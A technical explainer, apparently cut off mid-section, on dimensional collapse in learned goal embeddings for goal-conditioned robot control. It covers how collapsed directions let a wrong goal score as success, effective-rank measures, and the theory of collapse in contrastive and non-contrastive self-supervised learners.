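# Dimensional collapse in learned goal spaces: how low-rank embeddings lose the differences between goals

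## How a lost direction becomes a wrong goal

In goal-conditioned control, one agent learns to reach many different goals. Its user chooses a goal at run time, often by supplying a picture of the desired result, such as an open drawer or a block in the left-hand bin. The agent must then measure how far the current scene is from the pictured one. Comparing raw pixels works poorly because, as *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018) notes, similar configurations of the world can produce very different images. Many systems therefore use a neural network to turn each image into a short vector and compare the vectors. Dimensional collapse occurs when these vectors vary along fewer directions than their space has. Two goals that differ only along a missing direction get the same vector, so an agent that produces the wrong arrangement gets the same score as one that produces the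 right one.

### The latent goal and its two uses

The encoder φ is the network that turns an observation into a vector, called the embedding. For a current observation s and a goal observation g, the latent goal is φ(g) and the latent cost is the distance between φ(s) and φ(g). Straight-line distance and cosine similarity are the usual choices, according to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Some systems instead learn to estimate the number of time steps between two states.

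The latent cost can serve as a reward. *Imagined Goals* trains a policy, a network that maps observations and goals to actions, to maximize the negative latent distance. *Wish you were here* (Davchev, Sushkov and colleagues, 2021) trains robots on tasks such as plugging in an audio cable, with a reward of 1 when the latent distance falls below a threshold and 0 otherwise.

A planner can also use distance in latent space to rank plans. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder together with a predictor, which takes an embedding and an action and outputs the next embedding. At test time, a search procedure proposes many action sequences, and the predictor computes the embeddings each one would lead to. The planner sums the distances between these embeddings and the goal's embedding, acts on the sequence with the smallest total, and then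 plans again. This is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) world model, which predicts embeddings without reconstructing pixels.

In both uses the goal enters only through φ(g). Whatever the encoder drops from the goal picture, no later component can put back.

### Counting the directions in use

To see how many directions an embedding uses, one embeds a large sample of N observations and computes the covariance matrix

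C = (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ,

where zᵢ is the i-th embedding and z̄ the mean. The singular values of C, in descending order, form its spectrum, and each gives the variance along one principal direction. Under complete collapse every observation receives the same embedding and the whole spectrum is zero. Under dimensional collapse the embeddings do differ from one another, but part of the spectrum is zero or close to it. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, plotted this spectrum for SimCLR, a standard image learner, on the ImageNet photo collection. The embeddings had 128 coordinates, and a number of the singular values had dropped to zero.

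An exact count of non-zero singular values is brittle, since a value of 0.0001 counts as much as a value of 1. Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli proposed in 2007, is a softer count. Divide each singular value of the embeddings by their sum, so that the results p₁, p₂, … add up to 1, and take

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ).

If k directions carry equal weight and the others none, the measure equals k. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) lists other measures: the ordinary rank, a power-law fit to the spectrum and the area under it.

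Dividing by the sum removes all information about size, so effective rank can be high even when the embeddings have shrunk almost to a point, as long as their remaining spread is about equal in every direction. This probably explains an odd result in *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026). On Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, a world model without any anti-collapse penalty had an effective rank of 16.23, yet a linear readout of its embeddings recovered nothing about the block, the robot or the action (R², the share of variance explained, was 0.00 for all of them).

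### A worked example

Suppose the state has two coordinates, the position x of a gripper and the position y of a drawer. The encoder is linear and scales y by 0.05, so φ(x, y) = (x, 0.05y). The agent succeeds when the latent distance to the goal is below 0.1.

| Error in x | Error in y | True distance | Latent distance | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | failure |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | success |
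| 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.095 | success |
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.105 | failure |

The states that pass fill a thin ellipse around the goal, which extends 0.1 units from the centre along x and 2 units along y. A gripper 0.2 units out of place therefore fails, while a drawer a full unit out of place passes.

The same reasoning covers any invertible linear encoder W. Write e = s − g for the error in the state. The latent distance is then ‖We‖, and by the definition of singular values ‖We‖ ≥ σ_min‖e‖, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of W. A state passes when ‖We‖ < τ, with τ the threshold. Every passing state therefore satisfies

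‖e‖ < τ / σ_min.

Errors along the weakest direction can come arbitrarily close to this bound, so no tighter bound holds. Here the bound is 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 units. It grows as the gain on y shrinks. When the gain is exactly zero, there is no bound, because the ellipse becomes an infinite strip and a drawer in any position passes.

If a designer sets the threshold τ to tolerate an error of δ along the best-encoded direction, the largest undetected error is δ times the ratio of the strongest gain to the weakest. In the example, this is 0.1 × 20 = 2, as before. Multiplying all the gains and τ by ten doesn't change this error, because δ and the ratio stay the same.

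Calibrating the threshold on data may not help. Davchev and colleagues used demonstrations to measure how far the embedding moves over a few time steps (5 or 10, depending on the task), then set the threshold to the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. This is sensible, but it measures distance with the same encoder. If demonstrations move both the gripper and the drawer, the gripper's motion determines the threshold, and the drawer's error still has to be twenty times larger than the gripper's to exceed it.

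The ordinary rank of this embedding is 2, which doesn't reveal a problem. If x and y vary independently and by the same amount, the effective rank is about 1.21, or 1.02 if computed from the covariance matrix, where the gains are squared. Papers differ on this convention, so their numbers are not always comparable. In a large space, even effective rank does little to reveal a missing direction. An encoder with 99 equally strong directions and one missing has an effective rank of 99, and if the missing direction is the drawer, the undetected error has no upper limit.

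Real encoders are nonlinear, but the bound still applies approximately near a goal, with the matrix of the encoder's derivatives at that goal replacing W. The weak directions can therefore differ between goals. Far from the goal, a nonlinear encoder can also fail in ways that do not show up in any spectrum.

### Why more optimization does not repair it

Suppose the gain on y is zero. Two trajectories that differ only in y then earn the same reward, so every policy that gets x right is optimal, whatever it does to y. Longer training, a larger policy network or a wider search over plans will find policies that earn more of this reward, but the reward contains no information about y. The policy's input may also fail to identify the goal the user meant, since that input is usually φ(g), and two drawer positions that differ only in y now have the same φ(g).

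With a small gain and a threshold, better optimization can make the result slightly worse. The reward is the same everywhere inside the ellipse, and reinforcement learning normally discounts later rewards, so the best policy takes the quickest route to the ellipse's edge. From a starting error of 3 units in x and 1.5 in y, the shortest route runs almost straight along x and leaves about 1.4 of the 1.5 units of drawer error.

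If the reward is graded, such as the negative latent distance, and the gain on y is small but not zero, the maximum is still at the true goal and a perfect optimizer would find it. But moving the drawer by one unit changes the reward no more than moving the gripper by 0.05. Sensor noise, a prediction error of that size, or a modest penalty on effort will outweigh the difference.

Complete collapse is a different failure from losing one direction, and it is much easier to notice. An encoder trained only to make its embeddings predictable can do this by mapping everything to one vector, as *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) points out. Every state then scores as the goal, so an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score, and anyone who plots the latent cost will see that it is zero from the first step. When only one direction is missing,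 the agent does learn, its latent cost falls over training, and the gripper ends up where it should. Even test videos look right whenever the drawer was already in the requested position.

### Harmless and harmful losses

A low rank is not a fault in itself. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) requires a goal representation to keep enough information to express an optimal goal-reaching policy (sufficiency) and to drop whatever has no bearing on reaching the goal (noise invariance). The paper models an image as an underlying state plus irrelevant variation in how that state appears, and requires two images of the same state to have the same representation.

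In the drawer example, a bright and a dim photograph of the same open drawer should have the same embedding. Otherwise, the agent would face a goal it cannot reach, because it does not control the lamp. Dropping the lighting is therefore useful, but dropping the drawer's position is harmful because the user can ask for two goals that differ only in that position. A direction in the state space is goal-relevant if two goals that should be told apart differ along it. Collapse does harm when it removes a goal-relevant direction. The spectrum alone cannot show whether this has happened, because losing the drawer's position and losing the lighting each appear as one missing direction.

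The division is also not fixed. Many image learners train on altered copies of each picture and pull the copies' embeddings together, and Balestriero and colleagues stress that the choice of alterations decides which invariances the network learns. Training with greyscale copies removes colour from the embeddings, which doesn't matter for opening drawers but erases the difference that defines the goal when the task is to sort red blocks from blue ones.

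An embedding can also have the opposite fault and vary with details it should discard. In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested LeWorldModel, a small JEPA world model, on Cube, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves a cube. They took comparisons in which the model correctly placed a physically similar scene closer than a dissimilar one, then changed only the brightness, tint or surface pattern. On average, 19.58% of the correct comparisons flipped.

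### False successes on record

The same paper contains what may be the closest documented case of a misplaced object scoring as the better outcome. Zeng and colleagues took a failed Cube attempt, restored the simulator to the moment of planning, and ran another action sequence from the planner's own candidates. The original plan had left the cube 10.00 cm from its goal, while the alternative brought it to 1.49 cm and succeeded. They then encoded the real outcomes of both plans rather than predicted ones. The failure received a latent cost of 207.37 and the success 345.24, so the encoder itself represented the misplaced cube as closer to the goal.

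Lost rank is unlikely to be the cause here. LeWorldModel trains with SIGReg (Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization), a penalty that pushes embeddings towards a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. Zeng and colleagues present the case as evidence that a space can avoid collapse overall and still misorder physical states, but it is one hand-picked example. To measure how often such errors occur, they compared each scene with one physically near scene and one physically far scene. On Cube, the far scene was at least as close in the embedding as the near one 45.51% of the time, compared with 50% for an embedding unrelated to the physical state. The model still solved 69.67% of its Cube tasks, presumably because a planner only needs to rank correctly the outcomes it can reach from its current state.

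In another of their cases, the encoder was right but the predictor was wrong. The costs computed from the real outcomes correctly ranked a failing plan (227.16) as worse than a good one (81.32). The predicted costs were 2.87 for the failing plan and 55.00 for the good one, so the planner scored the failing plan as finishing almost exactly at the goal. The predictor can therefore cause a false success even when the embedding is sound, and repairing the encoder's spectrum would not fix it.

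Other reported failures seem to have other causes. Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models*, found that a reward based on cosine distance between latent states produced "poor policies that ignore objects". The robot's pose is easy to match and counts heavily in the distance, so the agent matches its pose and leaves the objects alone. In a simulated kitchen, the agent reached 6.02% of its goals with this reward and 37.50% with a learned time-step distance. With two blocks and two bins, it reached 45.83% and 69.44%. For a walking robot with no objects, the cosine reward did better, at 73.06% against 36.72%. The failure with objects resembles the worked example, with the robot as x and the objects as y, but Mendonca and colleagues attribute it to the weighting and report no spectrum.

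*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares latent distance with true distance for 7,140 pairs of positions in a simulated arena. Latent distance tracked true distance for pairs less than 20 units apart (a correlation of 0.668), then flattened out. Past about 120 units it began to fall, so a planner can move away from its goal while its score improves. Davchev and colleagues trace some errors to the threshold alone. When they calibrated it over too long a stretch of each demonstration, it rewarded "too many false positive states".

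Evidence about rank comes from different experiments. On Push-T, Fu and colleagues compared versions of a model that learns to predict actions as well as embeddings. With SIGReg, the effective rank was 42.90, and a linear readout explained 0.90 of the variance in the block's state and 0.86 in the robot's. In one version without SIGReg, the effective rank fell to 10.94, but the readout did almost as well (0.88 and 0.85). In another, which also predicted actions in a simpler way, the rank fell to 6.96, and the readout explained only 0.66 of the variance in the block's state but still 0.86 in the robot's. This loss of information about the object but not the robot is the pattern to worry about, though it is not itself a false success. A readout also shows only that information is present, and is weak evidence of how much that information affects the distance. In the worked example, a linear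 readout recovers y perfectly even though y has little weight in the distance.

*H-JEPA* (2026) reports a larger drop in effective rank on recordings of real robot manipulation. Without SIGReg, the rank fell to between 1 and 14 out of 384, and planning scored below a planner that does nothing. This links collapse to bad plans, but each setting had only one training run, and the result does not show an agent stopping at a wrong goal with a good latent score.

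No published case so far seems to show a misplaced object, a passing latent score and a spectrum that reveals the missing direction all together. Most studies measure planning success instead. Sobal and colleagues, for example, count a navigation run as successful when the agent's true position is within 1.4 pixels of the goal, whatever the latent distance. This is the right way to grade an agent, but it doesn't distinguish a false success, where the run passes in the embedding but fails in the world, from a failure caused by bad prediction or poor search. To separate them, an experimenter would have to record both results for each run and count the false successes.

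Researchers hold three views on the remedy. The first is to spread the embedding evenly over all its directions, as SIGReg does, so that no goal-relevant direction can shrink to nothing. The second is to constrain what the embedding encodes over time, for instance by requiring that the action between two consecutive embeddings be recoverable from them. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) uses this constraint as its only protection against collapse. The third is to weight directions unequally, or discard some on purpose, so that distance measures what matters to the goal. *Imagined Goals* (2018) allowed such weighting but found that equal weights worked better.

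## Why contrastive learners lose directions

Contrastive learners can lose directions even though their training pushes apart the embeddings of unmatched observations, called negatives. The training also pulls together the embeddings of two matched observations, called a positive pair. Image learners usually make a positive pair by altering one photograph twice, for instance by cropping or recolouring it. An agent's encoder can instead use two frames from the same trajectory.

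### The InfoNCE loss

Most contrastive learners use a loss called InfoNCE. In the form that Jing and colleagues analyse, with zᵢ′ as the partner of zᵢ, it is

L = −Σᵢ log [ exp(−‖zᵢ − zᵢ′‖²/2) / ( exp(−‖zᵢ − zᵢ′‖²/2) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²/2) ) ].

The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, when each embedding lies close to its partner and far from all the others. SimCLR scales every embedding to length 1 and replaces the squared distance with cosine similarity divided by a constant τ, called the temperature.

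Complete collapse makes this loss high, but embeddings can still lose some directions. If all embeddings coincide, each of the N terms in the denominator equals 1, so the fraction is 1/N and the loss per sample is log N. For a batch of 4,096 images, the size Jing and colleagues trained with, that is 8.3.

But the pressure to spread into more directions weakens long before every direction is in use. Suppose that partners coincide exactly, the samples spread evenly over the unit sphere of a k-dimensional subspace, and τ is 0.1. With 4,095 negatives, the loss per sample is roughly as follows.

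| Directions in use | Loss per sample |
|---|---|
| 0 (complete collapse) | 8.3 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 64 | 0.34 |
| 128 | 0.24 |

Negatives push samples apart, and a few directions can provide most of the distance needed. Going from 64 directions to 128 lowers the loss by only 0.10. If embeddings are not scaled to length 1, even a single direction can be enough. For example, if neighbouring samples sit 5 units apart on a line and partners coincide, the loss per sample is below 0.00001.

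Repulsion also cannot spread embeddings along a direction in which they do not already differ. The gradient on each embedding is a weighted sum of differences between embeddings, so it has no component along that direction. Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes*, prove the extreme case for losses based on cosine similarity. If all the embeddings are equal or lie on one line through the origin, the gradient is zero and training does not change them.

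The near-zero values in SimCLR's 128-dimensional ImageNet spectrum therefore need not mean that training went wrong. Jing and colleagues followed the standard recipe for 100 epochs and computed the spectrum on validation images. Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025) also found variance concentrated in part of the space when they trained SimCLR with 128-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs. Their alternative, presented in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, embeds each image as a probability distribution and penalizes departures from an even spread over the sphere. It nearly doubled the number of dominant directions on CIFAR-100.

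### When partners differ more than strangers

Jing and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that augmentation can be too strong. To show how, they take the simplest possible encoder, a single matrix W with z = Wx, and follow gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. The weights then evolve as

dW/dt = WX, with X = Σ̂₀ − Σ̂₁,

where

Σ̂₀ = Σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ and Σ̂₁ = Σᵢ (1 − αᵢᵢ)(xᵢ′ − xᵢ)(xᵢ′ − xᵢ)ᵀ.

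Σ̂₀ measures the differences between samples, and Σ̂₁ measures the differences between partners. The weight αᵢⱼ is negative j's share of the denominator for sample i, and αᵢᵢ is the partner's share. A closer negative has a larger share, so it repels the sample more strongly.

If X stays fixed, the solution is W(t) = W(0) exp(Xt). In a direction where the between-sample term is 1.0 and the within-pair term is 1.6, X is −0.6, so the encoder's gain shrinks as exp(−0.6t), and only 5% of the initial gain remains at t = 5. The encoder in the gripper-and-drawer example scaled the drawer's position by this same factor of 0.05.

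Jing and colleagues checked this with a 16 × 16 weight matrix, using data with equal variance in all 16 directions and augmentation noise in 8 of them. When the noise was strong enough, some of the matrix's singular values vanished.

Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022) argue in *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* that this competition is not enough to cause collapse. They add independent noise to every view, including negatives. Two unrelated views then differ by the noise as well as by the data, so noise along a direction strengthens both the pull between views of the same input and the push between unrelated views. Near W = 0, where all the shares are about equal, these two effects cancel exactly, and the only remaining term makes the weights grow along every direction in which the data vary. Plain InfoNCE with a linear encoder does not collapse in this setting,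 however strong the noise.

The objection looks right for plain InfoNCE, but additions used in practical training can bring collapse back. One is weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights. In the analysis by Ziyin and colleagues, weight decay removes any direction whose data variance is smaller than the decay strength, even without noise.

Fixing the length of the embeddings matters most, since SimCLR does it by default. Ziyin and colleagues model it as a constraint on the average squared length, so more variance along one direction leaves less for the others. If a is the data variance along a direction and c is the noise variance, then a/(a + c) is the fraction of the variation that partners share. When the encoder keeps d directions and the average squared length is 1, none of them can have a shared fraction more than 2/d below their average. For example, if nine directions have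 a shared fraction of 0.9 and a tenth has 0.5, the average is 0.86 and the lowest allowed fraction is 0.66, so the encoder cannot keep all ten. With 128 directions, a shared fraction can be only about 0.016 below the average. Strong augmentation can therefore still remove a direction, but this depends on its strength relative to the other directions.

### When layers multiply each other's gains

In Jing and colleagues' other explanation, collapse comes from implicit regularization, the tendency of gradient descent to favour some solutions (here low-rank ones) even when no term in the loss rewards them. This can happen without strong augmentation, but only in networks with at least two layers.

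Take an encoder with two matrices, z = W₂W₁x, and suppose X is positive in every direction. Each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights. During training the difference W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant while both matrices grow, so it becomes negligible, and the two layers end up with matching singular vectors. Each direction then passes through one singular value of W₁ and its counterpart in W₂. For the k-th direction, these evolve as

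dσ₁/dt = σ₁σ₂²X_k and dσ₂/dt = σ₂σ₁²X_k,

where X_k is the value of X along that direction. Each singular value grows in proportion to itself times the square of its partner, so a direction that starts weak in both layers falls further and further behind.

If both layers start with the same value s₀ and X_k = 1, the equations reduce to ds/dt = s³, and the gain through both layers is s² = 1/(1/s₀² − 2t). The table shows two directions over time.

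| Starting value in each layer | Gain at t = 0 | Gain at t = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0104 |

The gap between the two gains has grown from 25-fold to about 480-fold, although neither direction has an advantage in the data. In a one-layer encoder, both gains would have grown by the same factor, exp(t), and the gap would have stayed at 25-fold. The eigenvalues of the embedding covariance matrix scale with the square of the gains, so if the inputs vary equally along both directions, the eigenvalues differ by a factor of about 230,000. The weak direction therefore looks like zero on a plot of the spectrum, even though its gain has not shrunk.

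The formula makes the strong gain infinite at t = 2 only because it holds X fixed. When the strong gain reaches 5, two samples that differ by one unit along that direction are 5 units apart in the embedding, and each adds a term of about exp(−12.5), or 0.000004, to the other's denominator. By then most negatives have stopped pushing samples apart, so the weak direction stops growing. Only samples that are nearly identical along the strong direction still push each other apart along the weak one, so the choice of negatives can determine whether an encoder keeps a goal variable.

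In small simulations, Jing and colleagues found that adding layers caused more directions to collapse. The pattern was similar when they put ReLU, a common nonlinearity, between the layers. A single layer without strong augmentation didn't collapse.

How permanent is the loss? Ziyin and colleagues show that in their linear model, without the length constraint, every local minimum has the highest rank that the data and noise allow. Low-rank solutions are saddle points, which training can leave. On that account a weak direction would arrive eventually. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, worked out the waiting time for Barlow Twins, a learner without negatives that pushes the correlation matrix between partners' embeddings towards the identity. Their linear version learns one direction at a time. A direction with starting gain s₀ and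 covariance γ between partners stays small until about

t = −log(s₀²γ) / (8γ),

then grows quickly. With s₀ = 0.01, this gives 1.3 for γ = 0.9 and 14.4 for γ = 0.1, so a run that stops at t = 10 never learns the second direction. Simon and colleagues solved these equations only for Barlow Twins, but they saw the same steps when they trained deep image networks with SimCLR's loss.

### Frames of one trajectory as positive pairs

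None of these papers applies its theory to control, so the following is an extrapolation from their formulas. If a positive pair consists of two frames from one trajectory, the changes between the frames act as augmentation without any added noise. Some of those changes may be what the user wants to specify in a goal.

The formula for X makes this more precise. Take a state variable with variance v whose values in the two frames have correlation ρ, and draw the negatives from unrelated trajectories. The mean squared difference is 2v between unrelated frames and 2v(1 − ρ) within a pair. With equal shares for all samples, X is therefore proportional to

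2v − 2v(1 − ρ) = 2vρ.

A slow variable has ρ close to 1, and its gain grows fastest. If a variable's values in the two frames are unrelated, ρ is near 0 and the gain barely grows. If the two values tend to be opposites, ρ is negative and the gain decays. The earlier example, with terms of 1.0 and 1.6, has ρ = −0.6. A gripper that opens and closes regularly might have this ρ when the paired frames are about half a cycle apart. The cancellation that Ziyin and colleagues found for independent noise does not stop the gain on such a variable from decaying.

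Whether a variable counts as fast depends on the gap between the paired frames. Suppose the correlation between consecutive frames is 0.99 for a drawer's position and 0.9 for the angle of the robot's wrist, and that both correlations decay geometrically as the gap grows. If the paired frames are consecutive, the two variables have a similar influence on the embedding. If they are 50 frames apart, the correlations are 0.61 and 0.005, and the drawer's influence is over a hundred times the wrist's. A designer who widens the gap to capture longer-range structure may therefore remove the wrist angle from the goal.

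Depth widens such differences. In the two-layer encoder, if two variables with X = 1 and X = 0.1 both start with a gain of 0.25, their gains at t = 1.9 are 5.0 and 0.28, an 18-fold gap. An error in the faster-changing variable, which has the smaller gain, must be 18 times larger than an error in the slower one to add as much to the latent cost. The length constraint adds to the risk, because the shared fraction for paired frames is ρ. With 128 surviving directions and an average correlation of 0.99, a variable with a correlation of 0.9 falls well outside the allowance.

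This risk applies to any fast variable, whether it describes the robot or an object. The Push-T result of Fu and colleagues, in which the embedding lost information about the block but kept information about the robot, does not test this risk, because their model has no negatives. An object that moves only in short bursts could count as slow over most pairs, and a robot arm in constant motion could count as fast. A background that is fixed within each trajectory but differs between trajectories has ρ = 1, so it gets the strongest pull, whether or not it matters to the goal.

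### What the projector protects

SimCLR adds a small network, the projector, after the encoder. It computes the InfoNCE loss on the projector's output and discards the projector after training. The 128 coordinates in SimCLR's ImageNet spectrum are the projector's output. Users keep the encoder's output as the embedding, which has 2,048 coordinates in the experiments of Jing and colleagues.

SimCLR's 2,048-dimensional embedding collapsed when the model was trained without a projector, but not when it was trained with one. A linear classifier was then trained on each frozen encoder, a common test of how much usable information an embedding holds. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 51.5% without a projector, 61.1% with a linear projector and 66.5% with a two-layer nonlinear one.

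Dimensional collapse seems to occur mostly in the layer that feeds the loss. In *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026) compared the spectra of the encoder's last two layers on three image collections. Without a projector, the last layer collapsed and acted as a makeshift projector, while the spectrum of the layer before it was almost the same as with a projector. When the network had a separate projector, the low values in the spectrum appeared in the projector's last layer instead.

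The two-layer example suggests part of the reason. At t = 1.9 the gap between the two directions is about 480-fold across both layers, but each layer contributes only the square root of that, about 22-fold. If we treat W₂ as the projector and discard it, the remaining encoder still favours one direction, but only by about 22-fold. The linear theory therefore predicts that a projector partly protects the encoder from collapse. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not explain why a nonlinear projector does so much better than a linear one.

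*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) offers another explanation for why projectors help. It reports that removing the projector lowered accuracy by more than 2 points except on CIFAR-10, and hypothesizes that squeezing 2,048 dimensions into 128 leaves the optimizer fewer irrelevant directions to explore. Manna and colleagues doubt that a bottleneck fully explains the benefit. They imposed one on an encoder without a projector by fixing some of its 512 output coordinates at zero. On CIFAR-100, the tighter bottleneck did worse, with 49.4% accuracy at 200 free coordinates and 52.5% at 480. This is fair evidence against the idea that narrowness alone helps, although setting coordinates to zero is cruder than learning a projection.

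A projector does not always prevent collapse. *Towards the Sparseness of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) found full-rank encoder embeddings with either a linear or a nonlinear projector, but still observed collapse in larger networks and embedding spaces.

An agent that computes its latent cost from the projector's output is measuring distance in the space where collapse is usually worst. The encoder's output probably retains more of the goal, but InfoNCE never compared distances there. Even when classification accuracy is high, a variable can therefore be present in the encoder's output and contribute little to the distance, like the drawer's position in the gripper-and-drawer example.

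### What DirectCLR tests

If the two-layer theory is right, much of a trainable linear projector is redundant. The encoder's last layer can rotate to line up with the projector, so the projector needs no rotation and can be a diagonal matrix. Training also drives the projector towards low rank, so a designer could make it low-rank from the start. *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning* (2023) reports that its trained linear projector did not have full rank, which supports the claim that training lowers the rank.

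Jing and colleagues built DirectCLR, a method with no trainable projector, to test these claims. During training, it applies InfoNCE only to the first d₀ coordinates of the encoder's output, which is equivalent to using a fixed diagonal projector with d₀ ones followed by zeros. These are the ImageNet accuracies for different linear projectors.

| Projector | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5 |
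| Orthogonal (all singular values 1) | 52.2 |
| Trainable | 61.1 |
| Trainable, diagonal | 60.2 |
| Fixed, low-rank | 62.3 |
| Fixed, low-rank, diagonal (DirectCLR) | 62.7 |

The results fit both claims. Restricting the projector to a diagonal matrix lowers performance by at most a point, and fixing a low rank in advance works slightly better than learning the projector. An orthogonal projector, which only rotates the embedding, is barely better than no projector.

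The ignored coordinates learn useful features even though the loss is not computed on them. A classifier that used only the d₀ trained coordinates reached 47.9% accuracy, against 62.7% with the whole vector. Jing and colleagues attribute this to the encoder, a residual network in which each block adds its output to a copy of its input. The gradient enters the last block through d₀ coordinates, but the block's nonlinear layers spread it over all the coordinates of the block's input. The copy then carries the features trained this way to the output. When Jing and colleagues applied the loss to a different random set of coordinates at every step, accuracy fell to 43.0%, below SimCLR with no projector, presumably because the layers had no stable target to align with.

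DirectCLR therefore still has a projector in effect, because its last block acts as a nonlinear one, as Jing and colleagues acknowledge. Manna and colleagues add that random initial weights still feed the ignored coordinates, which keeps the variance of those coordinates above zero. If so, some of the rank in DirectCLR's spectrum comes from random features, and the spectrum overstates how much the encoder has learned.

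Results from their own remedy also support this. They penalized the encoder's last layer for departing from orthonormal weights, which keeps its singular values away from zero. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset, this raised accuracy without a projector from 45.82% to 46.82%. Applying the same penalty to the whole encoder lowered accuracy to 44.68%. The one-point gain from the last-layer penalty is small compared with the 15 points that a nonlinear projector added on full ImageNet, even allowing for the different datasets. Preventing weights from vanishing seems to recover only a little of what the projector provides.

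### Where the linear theory stops

The equations for dW/dt and for the singular values assume linear layers, infinitely small steps and no weight decay. The examples also hold X fixed. The alignment result also requires X to stay positive and the singular values within each layer to be distinct. With ordinary random starting weights, Jing and colleagues expect only groups of similar singular values to align. They still claim that strong augmentation causes collapse in nonlinear networks, but what counts as strong then depends on the network's capacity and the shape of the data, and they give no formula for it.

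Some of the linear model's predictions also hold in deep networks. Ziyin and colleagues trained a residual network and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR's loss, then rescaled the larger and smaller singular values of the last layer separately and plotted the loss. As they strengthened the augmentation, the minima moved as the linear model predicts for dimensional and then complete collapse. This supports the theory's account of the last layer, but it doesn't let us calculate which physical variable a deep encoder will drop. The figures for the drawer and the wrist therefore show a tendency and are not forecasts for a real robot.

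Repulsion itself can also cause collapse when gradient steps are too large. Li and colleagues placed 50 random embeddings in 50 dimensions, with partners already merged so that only repulsion acted, and ran gradient descent on InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.1. The embeddings spread out with step sizes of 0.01 and 0.1. With a step size of 1, they overshot, their mean shifted, and they ended up on a single line, where the gradient vanishes. The simulation moved the embeddings directly, without a network, so its step-size threshold does not translate into a learning rate for an encoder.

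## Why learners without negative pairs lose directions

Non-contrastive learners do not push the embeddings of unmatched observations apart. They train the embedding of one observation to predict the embedding of its partner, and a constant embedding would do this perfectly. The way training updates the network explains why these learners still keep some directions and determines which ones they lose.

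### A loss that a constant would minimize

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) introduced BYOL in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*. The online network embeds one altered copy of an image, and the target network embeds another. A small extra network, the predictor, is trained to output the target network's embedding given the online network's embedding. Gradients train only the online network and the predictor. The target network's weights are a slow moving average of the online network's weights.

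SimSiam, from Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, does without the moving average. One encoder produces both embeddings, z₁ and z₂, and the loss is

L = −cos( h(z₁), stopgrad(z₂) ),

where h is the predictor. The stop-gradient treats z₂ as a constant, so this term trains the network to move the prediction towards z₂ but never z₂ towards the prediction. SimSiam then swaps the two copies and averages the two losses.

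If the encoder maps every image to the same vector and h leaves that vector unchanged, the cosine is 1 and the loss is −1, its lowest possible value. Chen and He found that training reached this solution when they removed the stop-gradient. The loss fell to −1 almost immediately, the outputs stopped varying between images, and ImageNet accuracy was 0.1%, which is chance, compared with 67.7% with the stop-gradient.

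Removing the predictor also gave 0.1%. Without it, the gradients of the two halves of the loss add up to half the gradient of the plain cosine loss, so the stop-gradient only halves the step size. A predictor frozen at random weights failed too (1.5%), but not through collapse, since its loss stayed high.

Grill and colleagues offered a partial explanation of why BYOL avoids the constant solution. An optimal predictor outputs the average target given the online embedding, so the remaining error is the variance of the target that the embedding can't explain. Discarding information from the online embedding can never reduce that variance, so they conjectured that constant solutions are unstable. But dropping a direction that doesn't help to predict the target leaves the error unchanged, so the argument doesn't show that the embedding will keep such a direction.

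*How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) proposes a different mechanism, "de-centering". It splits the gradient into a part shared by all samples and a remainder, and finds that the predictor and stop-gradient make the shared part push embeddings away from their common mean. This would explain why the embeddings don't all merge, but it doesn't obviously determine which directions survive. Finding that out requires following each direction separately.

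### Following one direction

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, did this for a linear encoder W and a linear predictor W_p. They assume that the data have variance 1 in every direction and that the alterations add independent noise of variance s, again the same in every direction. They also include weight decay of strength h. (In their notation, s is σ² and h is η.)

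Their main result concerns the correlation matrix of the embeddings, F = E[zzᵀ]. If the predictor's matrix W_p is symmetric, the difference FW_p − W_pF shrinks exponentially during training as long as a certain matrix built from F and W_p stays positive definite. Once the difference is zero, F and W_p have the same eigenvectors. The predictor then multiplies each eigenvector of F by a number p, and each direction evolves independently of the others.

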